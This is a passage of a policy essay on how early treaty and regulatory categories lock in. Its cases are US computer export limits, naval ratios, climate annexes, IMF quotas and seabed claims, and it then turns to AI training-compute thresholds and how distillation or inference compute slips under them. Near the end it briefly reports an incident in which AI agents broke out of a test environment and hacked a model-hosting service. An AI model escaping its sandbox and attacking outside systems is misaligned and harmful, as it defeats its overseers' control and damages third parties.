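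Countries could also move between tiers. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic moved up to Tier 1 in 1999 after joining NATO, and Clinton merged the first two tiers in January 2001. But the 1997 law fixed part of Tier 3. It barred the president from removing any non-NATO nuclear-weapon state, "as defined by Article IX" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which meant Russia and China. A separate clause kept India, Israel and Pakistan in Tier 3 because they had not joined the treaty. The law thus applied the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states to computer exports thirty years later, and the provision is still in the U.S. Code.

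### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, examined these decisions repeatedly. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 rules relied on a Stanford University study that offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The Defense Department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Yet GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and their main competitors' governments had similar controls.

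Two years later the auditors criticised the limits from the opposite side. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers could link ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The new limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, so a country could exceed it by buying more machines. The report also found that the president's justification covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that limit.

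The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The group's members said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available, and the administration repeated this to Congress. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers that the administration had named, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because industry had made its case informally.

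Faster chips explain only part of that increase. In August 2000 officials based the limit on an expected eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS. In 2002 they based it on a 32-processor computer rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, seven times as much. Most of the difference came from using four times as many processors, since each one was less than twice as fast. The limit therefore depended heavily on which computer officials treated as ordinary, and the companies selling the computers told them which one that was.

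The industry nevertheless had a strong case for raising the limits. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit, and no agency could have licensed them all. The State Department also argued that clusters had made it futile to control single machines, although a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had found that a cluster could not match a single powerful computer.

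A computer remains just as useful to a weapons designer after it goes on general sale. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS machine, and anybody could do the same calculations on a later desktop. Wide availability can show that a control no longer works, but not whether the control was protecting something important. The administration needed to answer both questions. According to GAO, it revised the limits several times without adequate justification.

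### Ten years to replace a bad measure

Raising the threshold was much easier than replacing MTOPS. The Stanford study had already found it a poor measure in 1995. In 2000 and 2001, a Pentagon advisory board, GAO and the Washington research institute CSIS all called for dropping it. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the computer controls but kept them because the 1997 law, which set its threshold in MTOPS, required them. The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the law's provisions.

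The replacement came in December 2005 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules the following April. The old formula gave credit for calculations on short numbers, which ordinary chips had learned to do cheaply for video and sound. This could overstate their scientific power by a factor of two. The new one counts only calculations on long, precise numbers and weights them by type of processor:

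adjusted peak performance = Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the speed of processor i in trillions of operations per second. The weight wᵢ is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75, which a vector computer reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and a cluster of ordinary chips reached at 2.5 trillion. Officials took account of clusters that China had already built. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress still did not fully meet the 1997 law.

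Meanwhile, other, lower thresholds in the regulations were far out of date. One anti-terrorism control still applied from 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, and officials converted it into the new unit without changing its level. Another threshold, for processing licence applications, stayed at 500 MTOPS through several increases in the main limit because officials overlooked it each time.

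### How far the likeness to training compute goes

Training compute is also a proxy that officials can measure before anyone has done harm. A developer's skill and data matter as well as its hardware, as they did in weapons design. In 1998 the US Energy Department concluded that fast computers would help a nuclear programme mainly if it had good data from past tests. The argument over short numbers has a close parallel in AI, because developers increasingly train models with low-precision arithmetic, and a plain count of operations treats rough and precise ones alike. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them what the next generation of systems will look like.

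The comparison between MTOPS and training compute starts to fail when machines are clustered. MTOPS measured the speed of one machine, so users could get around the limit by splitting the work among many. Training compute is the total number of operations, so a run of 10^26 operations counts the same on one chip or on ten thousand. A developer has to avoid that threshold in other ways, such as training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer when it answers.

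The two export rules also restricted sales, so every purchase from a foreign competitor weakened the case for the rules. A law that requires a developer to test and report still serves a purpose when a company abroad is not bound by it, although the developer will certainly object. Controls on AI chips are more like the export rules, and they have also sorted countries into tiers.

The most important difference is that an AI threshold can also go out of date by missing dangerous models. As technology improved, more and more harmless products exceeded the missile and computer thresholds. Their makers lost sales and lobbied until governments raised the number or reinterpreted it. Developers caught by an AI threshold as computation gets cheaper will probably lobby too. But a developer whose better training methods keep a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to ask for a lower one.

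## Which early categories were overturned, and what does that show about cause?

The nuclear cutoff date is a good example of lock-in partly because it lasted. Governments have dropped or rewritten plenty of early definitions, but few historians study those. Anyone who generalizes from famous cases will conclude that early categories endure, whether or not most do.

We also can't tell why some categories survived by looking only at the survivors. Imagine 100 early categories, of which 20 are still in force after fifty years, and suppose that in 10 of those 20, the parties that benefited could veto amendments. Whether the veto helped depends on how many of the original 100 had one, which we can't learn from the survivors alone. If 20 had one, half of the categories with a veto survived, compared with an eighth of the others, so a veto made survival four times as likely. If 50 had one, a fifth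 of each group survived and the veto made no difference.

Another objection is that categories may only record power that already exists. Strong states write definitions that suit them and later keep getting their way because they are strong, so the definitions would have no effect of their own. If so, categories should change when power shifts and hold when it does not. Naval limits, climate duties, votes at the International Monetary Fund and claims to the deep seabed offer a test, because in each an early category was overturned, was changed or mattered much less than its drafters expected.

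### Battleships at 5:5:3

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped a race to build battleships. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each of five powers could maintain. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) lists the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, which is a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies.

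In a November 1921 telegram (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*), the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, maintained that his government had not picked a ratio for Japan but had taken the fleets as they stood, counting part-built ships according to their progress. By that measure Japan had closer to 50 percent of American strength than 60, so he considered 60 generous.

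Hughes had still chosen what to record, and counting part-built ships favoured the United States, which had fifteen capital ships under construction. Japan got no credit for the large programme it had planned but not begun. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts that Japanese naval planners wanted at least 70 percent of American tonnage. They reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's tonnage if Japan had 70 percent, and 1.67 times if it had 60 percent. The difference between the two limits was 52,500 tons for Japan, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Japan accepted 60 percent, partly to save money and partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the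 western Pacific.

The categories then changed what navies built. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) point out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had barely used their allowances for aircraft carriers. The treaty also let each power convert two hulls into carriers that it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States converted *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Navies would probably have built carriers anyway, but the treaty gave admirals a reason to build them early and large, which a treaty that only recorded existing power would not have done.

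All five powers had to agree to amend the Washington Naval Treaty, so those favored by its ratios could veto changes. But Article XXIII let any one of them end the treaty for all five, from the end of 1936, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) conceded that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, but argued that countries should have equal security, which did not mean equal fleets because their defensive needs differed. The ratios lapsed at the end of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size.

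The balance of power had not moved far enough to explain why Japan ended the ratio. Japan had seized Manchuria and kept its fleet close to the limit, while the United States had built less than the treaty allowed for years. But American industry was still many times larger than Japan's. A ratio based on shipbuilding capacity would have been much worse for Japan than 5:3, and once the limits were gone, the United States easily outbuilt Japan. Japan overturned a category that was probably in its favour because its leaders resented it and the treaty gave them a simple way to end it.

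If a state withdraws from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty and its definition of a nuclear-weapon state stay in force for the other members. The naval powers could not keep their ratios without Japan, because the American and British limits made sense only if Japan accepted one too.

### The climate treaty's list of rich countries

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 listed countries by name in annexes. Annex I covered most of the industrialised democracies and the former communist countries of Europe. These countries were expected to lead in cutting emissions. Annex II, a shorter list without the former communist countries, covered those that had to help pay for action elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for Annex I countries for 2008 to 2012 and none for developing countries.

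Like the ozone treaty, Kyoto set most of these limits as a percentage cut from a past year, in this case 1990. Russia and Ukraine promised only to stay at their 1990 level, and by 1997 their heavy industry had collapsed along with the Soviet economy. On those terms, a country that emitted 100 units in 1990 could emit 500 over the five years. If it emitted only 65 a year, it could sell the remaining 175 units or save them for the next period. Critics called these surpluses "hot air". I4CE (2014), a French research institute, found that the 36 countries with final commitments had promised to cut emissions by 4 percent and had cut them by 24 percent. Hot air equaled 18.5 percent of base-year emissions.

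The baseline gave the former Soviet bloc a very large surplus of emissions allowances. The total surplus came to more than 13 billion tonnes, of which Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion, according to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*. Climate Action Network's *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* puts the price of an allowance at 13 euros a tonne in 2008 and less than half a euro in 2012. At those prices, Russia's surplus would have been worth about 75 billion euros in 2008 and under 3 billion in 2012, although Russia could never have sold so much at the 2008 price.

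At Doha in 2012, governments cancelled any new allowance above a country's recent emissions, so that no country could build up another surplus by choosing a weak target. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected strongly, but the conference president declared the package adopted. Countries that took no target for the second period could not sell their surplus to those that did, and several likely buyers promised not to buy old surplus anyway (Carbon Market Watch, 2013). Russia took no second target, and its privilege had depended on other countries choosing to buy its surplus.

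Moving a country between the lists was much harder. The convention required governments to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could move a country only "with the approval of the Party concerned", according to UNFCCC's *Proposal to amend the lists in Annexes I and II* (2001). Every country exempt from emissions limits could therefore veto the loss of its own exemption. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar grew rich and stayed off Annex I. The few countries added were mostly small or newly independent European states.

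Even countries that wanted to change category had trouble doing so. Turkey was on both Annex I and Annex II because it belonged to the OECD, a group of industrialised democracies, although it was much poorer than most members. In 1997 it began asking to be removed from both lists, and governments discussed the request at four annual conferences without agreeing. In 2001 they removed it from Annex II but left it on Annex I with a note about its special circumstances. In 1998 Argentina wanted to volunteer for an emissions target, but it could get a formal one only by joining Annex I. Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, examined similar attempts by Belarus and Kazakhstan and blamed the difficulty on onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about environmental integrity.

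Other exempt countries had a reason to discourage Argentina from volunteering, since one volunteer would put pressure on the rest. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, tested whether the lists themselves produced this solidarity. They coded who supported and who opposed whom in more than 58,000 interactions from the negotiations between 1995 and 2013. They compared pairs of countries on the same side of the Annex I line with pairs on opposite sides, controlling for income, emissions, region, trade, aid and membership of the same negotiating coalition. Being on the same side raised the predicted probability of cooperation by 7 to 27 percent. Exempt countries cooperated with each other most on emissions cuts, where they had a privilege to protect. The effect did not grow over time, though it should have if shared membership had slowly created a shared identity.

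This is the best evidence in these cases that a category can create interests as well as reflect them. *Constructed peer groups and path dependence in international organizations* (2014), an earlier study co-written by Castro, found a similar result in statements made between 2007 and 2009. But countries were not assigned to the lists at random. The lists closely followed the older division between industrialised countries and the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations since 1964, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of the lists from that of the older division.

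In 2015, the Paris Agreement replaced the list's emissions duties with a rule that every country sets its own target and reports on it. By then China was by far the largest emitter, and countries with duties were leaving a system that no longer covered most emissions. The United States had never ratified Kyoto, largely because it exempted China and India. Canada had withdrawn, and Japan and Russia had refused a second round of limits. Developing countries could accept the new rule because they kept control of what they promised.

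For finance, the Paris Agreement kept the old division between developed and developing countries but dropped the old list. It requires "developed country Parties" to provide money and encourages others to do so voluntarily, but does not define "developed". In practice, governments still read the phrase much as they did in 1992. Before the 2024 conference, Singapore's environment minister, Grace Fu, explained that her country counts as developing and so contributes by choice (*S'pore contributing to global climate finance voluntarily*). The UNFCCC decision from that conference set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, "with developed country Parties taking the lead".

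The category of paying countries has held up better than the funding. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Xinhua's *COP31 delegates call for urgent climate finance, justice for developing nations* (2026) quotes Bangladesh's environment minister complaining that the promised contribution "was not obligatory on anybody". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey ended with many developing countries criticising the lack of progress on finance. A country that becomes rich has little reason to volunteer to join the paying countries, and those already in the category can pay less.

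### Votes at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. It gives each member a quota, which fixes how much the member pays in. The quota also largely determines the member's votes, guides how much it may borrow and sets its share when the Fund distributes new reserve assets (IMF, 2026).

Unlike the climate lists, IMF quotas come up for review at least every five years. The quota formula dates from 2008 and depends mainly on the size of a country's economy, so in principle votes should follow economic power. But changing quotas takes 85 percent of all votes, so any member or group with more than 15 percent can block a change. The United States, with about 16.5 percent, is the only member that can do so alone. Ordinary loans and many other decisions need only a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The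 International Monetary Fund*.

The United States has kept its veto at the IMF despite losing the voting strength that first supported it. At the IMF's founding, it had about a third of the votes, and a quota change needed 80 percent. As the American share fell towards 20 percent, members raised the required majority to 85 percent, in two steps completed in 1978. The share has since dropped well below 20 percent, but the United States can still block a quota change.

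In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies. China's share of the votes would rise from under 4 percent to about 6. The US administration had helped to negotiate the reform, which left the American veto intact, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. According to the IMF, members could pay for their larger quotas only after a linked amendment on its executive board came into force on 26 January 2016. A body that took no part in negotiating a treaty can therefore still block it, since Congress held up a change that took almost nothing from the United States.

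The next increase left relative power unchanged, because in 2023 the governors agreed to raise every quota by the same 50 percent. They also asked the IMF for proposals by June 2025 on realigning shares. Congress had not approved even the uniform increase by April 2026, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). The following month the IMF published a paper on giving members more time to consent (*Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)). Members have a set of guiding principles instead of a new formula, and one of these is to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

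China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has about 6 percent of IMF votes. T20 Brasil's *Reimagining the IMF*, a paper for the G20 group of large economies, argues that African countries have had small quotas since the IMF began and need larger ones because they are more exposed to shocks. A quota formula that matched economic size exactly would help China but do little for most of Africa.

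China and others have built alternatives to the IMF. In 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed on a $100 billion pool of reserves to lend one another. But they stayed in the IMF, and a country normally needs an IMF programme to borrow more than 30 percent of its allowance from the pool. They would lose a good deal by leaving the IMF, so they have pressed for larger shares as members.

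### Pioneer investors on the seabed

In the 1970s mining companies expected to make fortunes from nodules of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on the deep ocean floor. The United Nations had declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind, and the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 created an authority to license mining there. Companies and governments that had already spent heavily on exploration wanted protection, and a United Nations resolution attached to the convention protected them as "pioneer investors".

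An applicant qualified by spending at least $30 million on seabed work before 1 January 1983, including at least a tenth on surveying a particular site. Developing countries had two more years. According to *Pioneer investor duties considered*, a registered pioneer was assured of a mining contract in return for a proposed fee of $1 million a year and for providing technology and training to the authority's own mining company. Madagascar's delegate called the developing countries' acceptance of this protection "a great concession", according to a United Nations record of the 1982 debate.

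The cutoff turned out to be fairly flexible. India, which had missed the nuclear cutoff, met this one and in 1987 became the first registered pioneer. A preparatory commission relaxed the deadlines in 1986 to let in more developing and eastern European countries. United Nations papers show that South Korea joined on 2 August 1994, three months before the convention came into force. By then there were seven registered pioneers.

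The United States and other industrial countries meanwhile refused to join the convention because of its mining rules. They had passed their own mining laws and could license companies without it. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules, dropping compulsory technology transfer and the annual fee for explorers. Most industrial countries then joined, although the United States never did. The pioneers kept their claims, with fewer duties attached to them.

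So far the claims have been worth little. In 2001 and 2002 the seven pioneers received exploration contracts, which the authority has extended repeatedly, but none has mined the international seabed commercially. Metal prices fell short of the forecasts of the 1970s, and mines on land remained cheaper. Later applicants, including companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, also got exploration contracts. The pioneers chose sites early, which could still matter if mining becomes profitable. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under the American law of 1980, and licences issued under it could compete with the authority's system.

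### Exit, vetoes and power

Whether an early category lasts plausibly depends on whether those it disadvantages can leave, whether those it favours can block amendment, and how far real power has moved since governments wrote it.

| Category | Could the disadvantaged leave? | Could the winners block amendment? | How far had power moved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratios | Yes, ending the treaty for all | Yes | Somewhat | Lapsed in 1936 |
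| Climate list: emissions | Yes | Yes, each for itself | A lot | Replaced in 2015 |
| Kyoto surpluses | Yes, by not buying | No | Little | Lost nearly all value |
| Climate list: finance | Yes, or pay less | Yes, each for itself | A lot | Division survives, duty weak |
| IMF quotas | Only at high cost | Yes | A lot | Shares shift slowly |
| Pioneer investors | Yes | Partly | Industry never arrived | Little value so far |

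Countries' ability to leave seems to matter most in whether a category is overturned. Strong vetoes protected both the naval ratios and the emissions list, but both fell when countries they disadvantaged stopped taking part. At the IMF, where members would lose a lot by leaving, a large shift in economic power has changed voting shares only slightly. Leaving has more effect when the remaining countries need something from those that leave. Once Japan left, the other naval powers had little reason to keep their own limits. Under Kyoto, Russia's surplus emissions allowances lost their value because the countries that would have bought them weren't taking part.

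The IMF is also the hardest case to explain if categories only record power. China's votes would then have grown roughly in line with its economy, and they have not. A defender of that view could reply that the dollar still dominates world finance, so the United States has more real power than output figures suggest. That may be true, but testing it requires a measure of power that doesn't depend on who wins the argument over quotas, since that is the outcome power is supposed to explain.

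The naval case also fits poorly, because the ratios were abandoned without a comparable shift in industrial strength. The emissions list fits better, because it was replaced after China's emissions had overtaken every other country's. But replacing it took about two decades, and the list may have hardened opposition to the change.

The table's six cases are too few to weigh the three factors against one another. Even if each factor is reduced to yes or no, there are eight possible combinations, more than there are cases, and most of the answers in the table are matters of judgement. The factors are also correlated, because a powerful state is more likely to obtain a veto and more able to do without a treaty. And these cases were easy to find because people still argue about them, so they have the same selection problem as the nuclear date.

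A small set of cases can refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough. The naval ratios show that unequal categories backed by vetoes do not always last, and IMF quotas show that categories do not always change in line with economic power. Detailed histories can also show a mechanism at work, as when Congress held up the 2010 IMF reform for five years. But these cases cannot show how often early categories lock in, or how long the nuclear cutoff date would have lasted with a different amendment clause. To estimate how often lock-in happens, a researcher would have to list every category in, say, all the treaties of one period, record each one's exit and amendment rules before looking at what became of it, and then count how many locked in.

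## Where did the compute thresholds for AI come from, and whom do they cover now?

The first compute threshold in AI law came from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but three American states have since written the same threshold into law. The European Union chose a threshold one-tenth as high.

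### A stopgap that stuck

Biden's order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the interim threshold was 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, again with 10^26, but had not completed it when Trump took office. The lower threshold for biological models ended with the order.

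The order gives no reason for either figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The American threshold was almost five times as high, and no model on the market had reached it. Officials probably wanted a round number that would exempt every model already on sale and cover the next generation. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, finds no strong technical basis for the threshold.

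The case for using compute is stronger than the case for any particular threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that developers can estimate compute before training and that others can verify it afterwards. Large training runs also cost so much that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. But the article recommends using compute only to identify which models need closer scrutiny, and only with a mechanism for updating the threshold.

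European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden's order. The European Commission said this covered the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The European threshold was therefore just below the leading models, while the American one had been set above them. On the day of the agreement, the European threshold covered no European company. France, Germany and Italy had argued a few weeks earlier against binding rules for such models, partly to protect companies like Mistral, the leading French developer. Mistral Large, released in February 2024, exceeded the threshold by Epoch's estimate, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

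In California, Senator Scott Wiener used the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a bill he introduced in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which uses the same threshold. In that bill's findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks later and may need another law.

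| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it identifies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | Models to report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Models with systemic risk | In force |
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | 10^23 | General-purpose models | In use |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Frontier models | In force |
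| New York RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Frontier models | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | Frontier models | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | 10^26 | Frontier models | Draft in Congress |

New York gave up part of its law to match California's. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the law originally covered distilled models, which are small models that learn from the output of a larger one, and had a separate test of whether the training compute cost $100 million. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both with California's language. This gave companies a single definition to comply with, but New York lost a provision aimed at one of the best-known ways round a compute threshold. This is the coordination effect that Pierson describes. The 10^26 threshold became the natural choice for each new legislature because others had already chosen it, whatever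 its merits.

The number also served a purpose other than reporting. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the federal AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule, used 10^26 to identify "controlled models".

### Six operations per parameter per token

In symbols, the usual rule of thumb for training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues popularised it in a 2020 paper, when both men worked on language models at OpenAI. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Only active parameters count, because many recent models send each token through a small part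 of the network and leave the rest idle.

A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly ten times the European threshold and 4 percent short of the American one. With 42 trillion tokens the total would be just over 10^26, so a developer could avoid the American category by leaving out a twentieth of the data.

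The result also depends on which operations count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard, and that most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The AI Act and California's SB 53 include more. The total under SB 53 includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the California Department of Technology. If the developer in the example uses another 5 × 10^24 operations on these later stages, the total comes to 1.01 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under SB 53 even though the usual estimate would leave it exempt.

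Europe's lowest threshold is 10^23, which the Commission's guidelines explain as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the same formula, that amount is about 17 trillion tokens (10^23 divided by six billion). A run of this size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Epoch AI, so fairly modest companies can afford to train models in the general-purpose class.

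### The same ability for less

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Epoch found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Another group of researchers estimated a factor of three, and Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, guessed about four.

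Take the middle figure, and start with a model just over the American line.

| Years later | Compute for the same ability | Over 10^26? | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just over 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

A developer who stays just under 10^26 operations in the third year can train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 operations at the start. The exemption therefore covers increasingly capable models without any change in the text.

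Falling prices have the opposite effect. Whether the threshold ends up too strict or too loose depends on what makes a model dangerous. It becomes too loose if the danger is a fixed ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen, because models below the threshold will eventually have that ability. If the danger lies mainly in being far ahead of everybody else's defences, the threshold becomes too strict, because it will cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders. Some risks can be of the first kind and others of the second, so no single threshold can suit both.

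Progress may also be getting faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) measures how well 13 OpenAI models predict unseen text. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs could account for part of this speedup, so it does not translate directly into a new rate for the table. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

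Distillation is a more direct way to stay under the threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens of training data for a student model with 30 billion active parameters, which trains on those and nine trillion other tokens. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Generating the data takes another 8 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter per token, and the AI Act counts these operations too. The total of 2.6 × 10^24 is about a quarter of the European threshold, although the student may have gained much of the larger model's capability.

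Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, also weakens the link between compute and ability. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason at length before it answers. The two had about the same error at the end of pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 and the AI Act count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but an operation used at this stage can add far more ability than one used in pretraining.

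Alternatives to compute thresholds have problems too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on pretraining error. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Anthropic warned that such a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A compute threshold that covers every stage of training at least avoids that incentive.

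No threshold in the table of rules counts the operations a model performs when people use it. Each token of an answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, so an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10^16. It would take 2.4 billion such answers to match the compute used to train the model. For any single user, longer reasoning therefore takes far less compute than training a bigger model, and on many hard problems it works about as well. A developer can sell that extra ability without adding to the compute total that the rules count.

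### Who is above the lines

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained at the scale of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* records that developers announced about two more a month during 2024. By mid-2025 Epoch's list had 33 models from twelve organisations. Six of the organisations were large American developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The others were the American start-up Inflection, France's Mistral, the oil company Saudi Aramco, and ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China. Only xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch marked as speculative) had estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

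Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether many models are above the European threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers training compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for one version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Six of the 33 models Epoch lists as above the threshold have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed it. An auditor with a company's records could make much better estimates, so compute may well be verifiable in principle, but for now the public mostly has to rely on companies to disclose it.

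Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed the American threshold. The researchers modelled the size of the largest training run each year, then how far behind it other developers would be.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 | Largest computing cluster in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
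| Trends continue | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Boom shared by many developers | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

These figures leave out models that developers make by further training an existing one. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as a single model because the Chinese company built R1 on V3. A regulator that counted such models separately would have a longer list. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold, which was meant to cover a handful of exceptional models.

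The projections concern compute, which no longer closely tracks a model's ability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figures include reinforcement learning, according to a later post by McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

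Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that page, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the threshold. He guesses that the models below it include several versions of Claude Opus. A developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer under SB 53, so Anthropic probably still counts as one. But duties such as publishing a report with each new frontier model do not apply to models below the threshold. Some of the most capable models in the world are therefore not "frontier models" under California law, although Grok 3, which is much weaker, is one.

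McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for a gap that had already caused trouble in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But that threshold may have concerned harm rather than compute. SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and if the hack fell short on that ground, a lower compute threshold would have made no difference.

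### The dispute over 10^25

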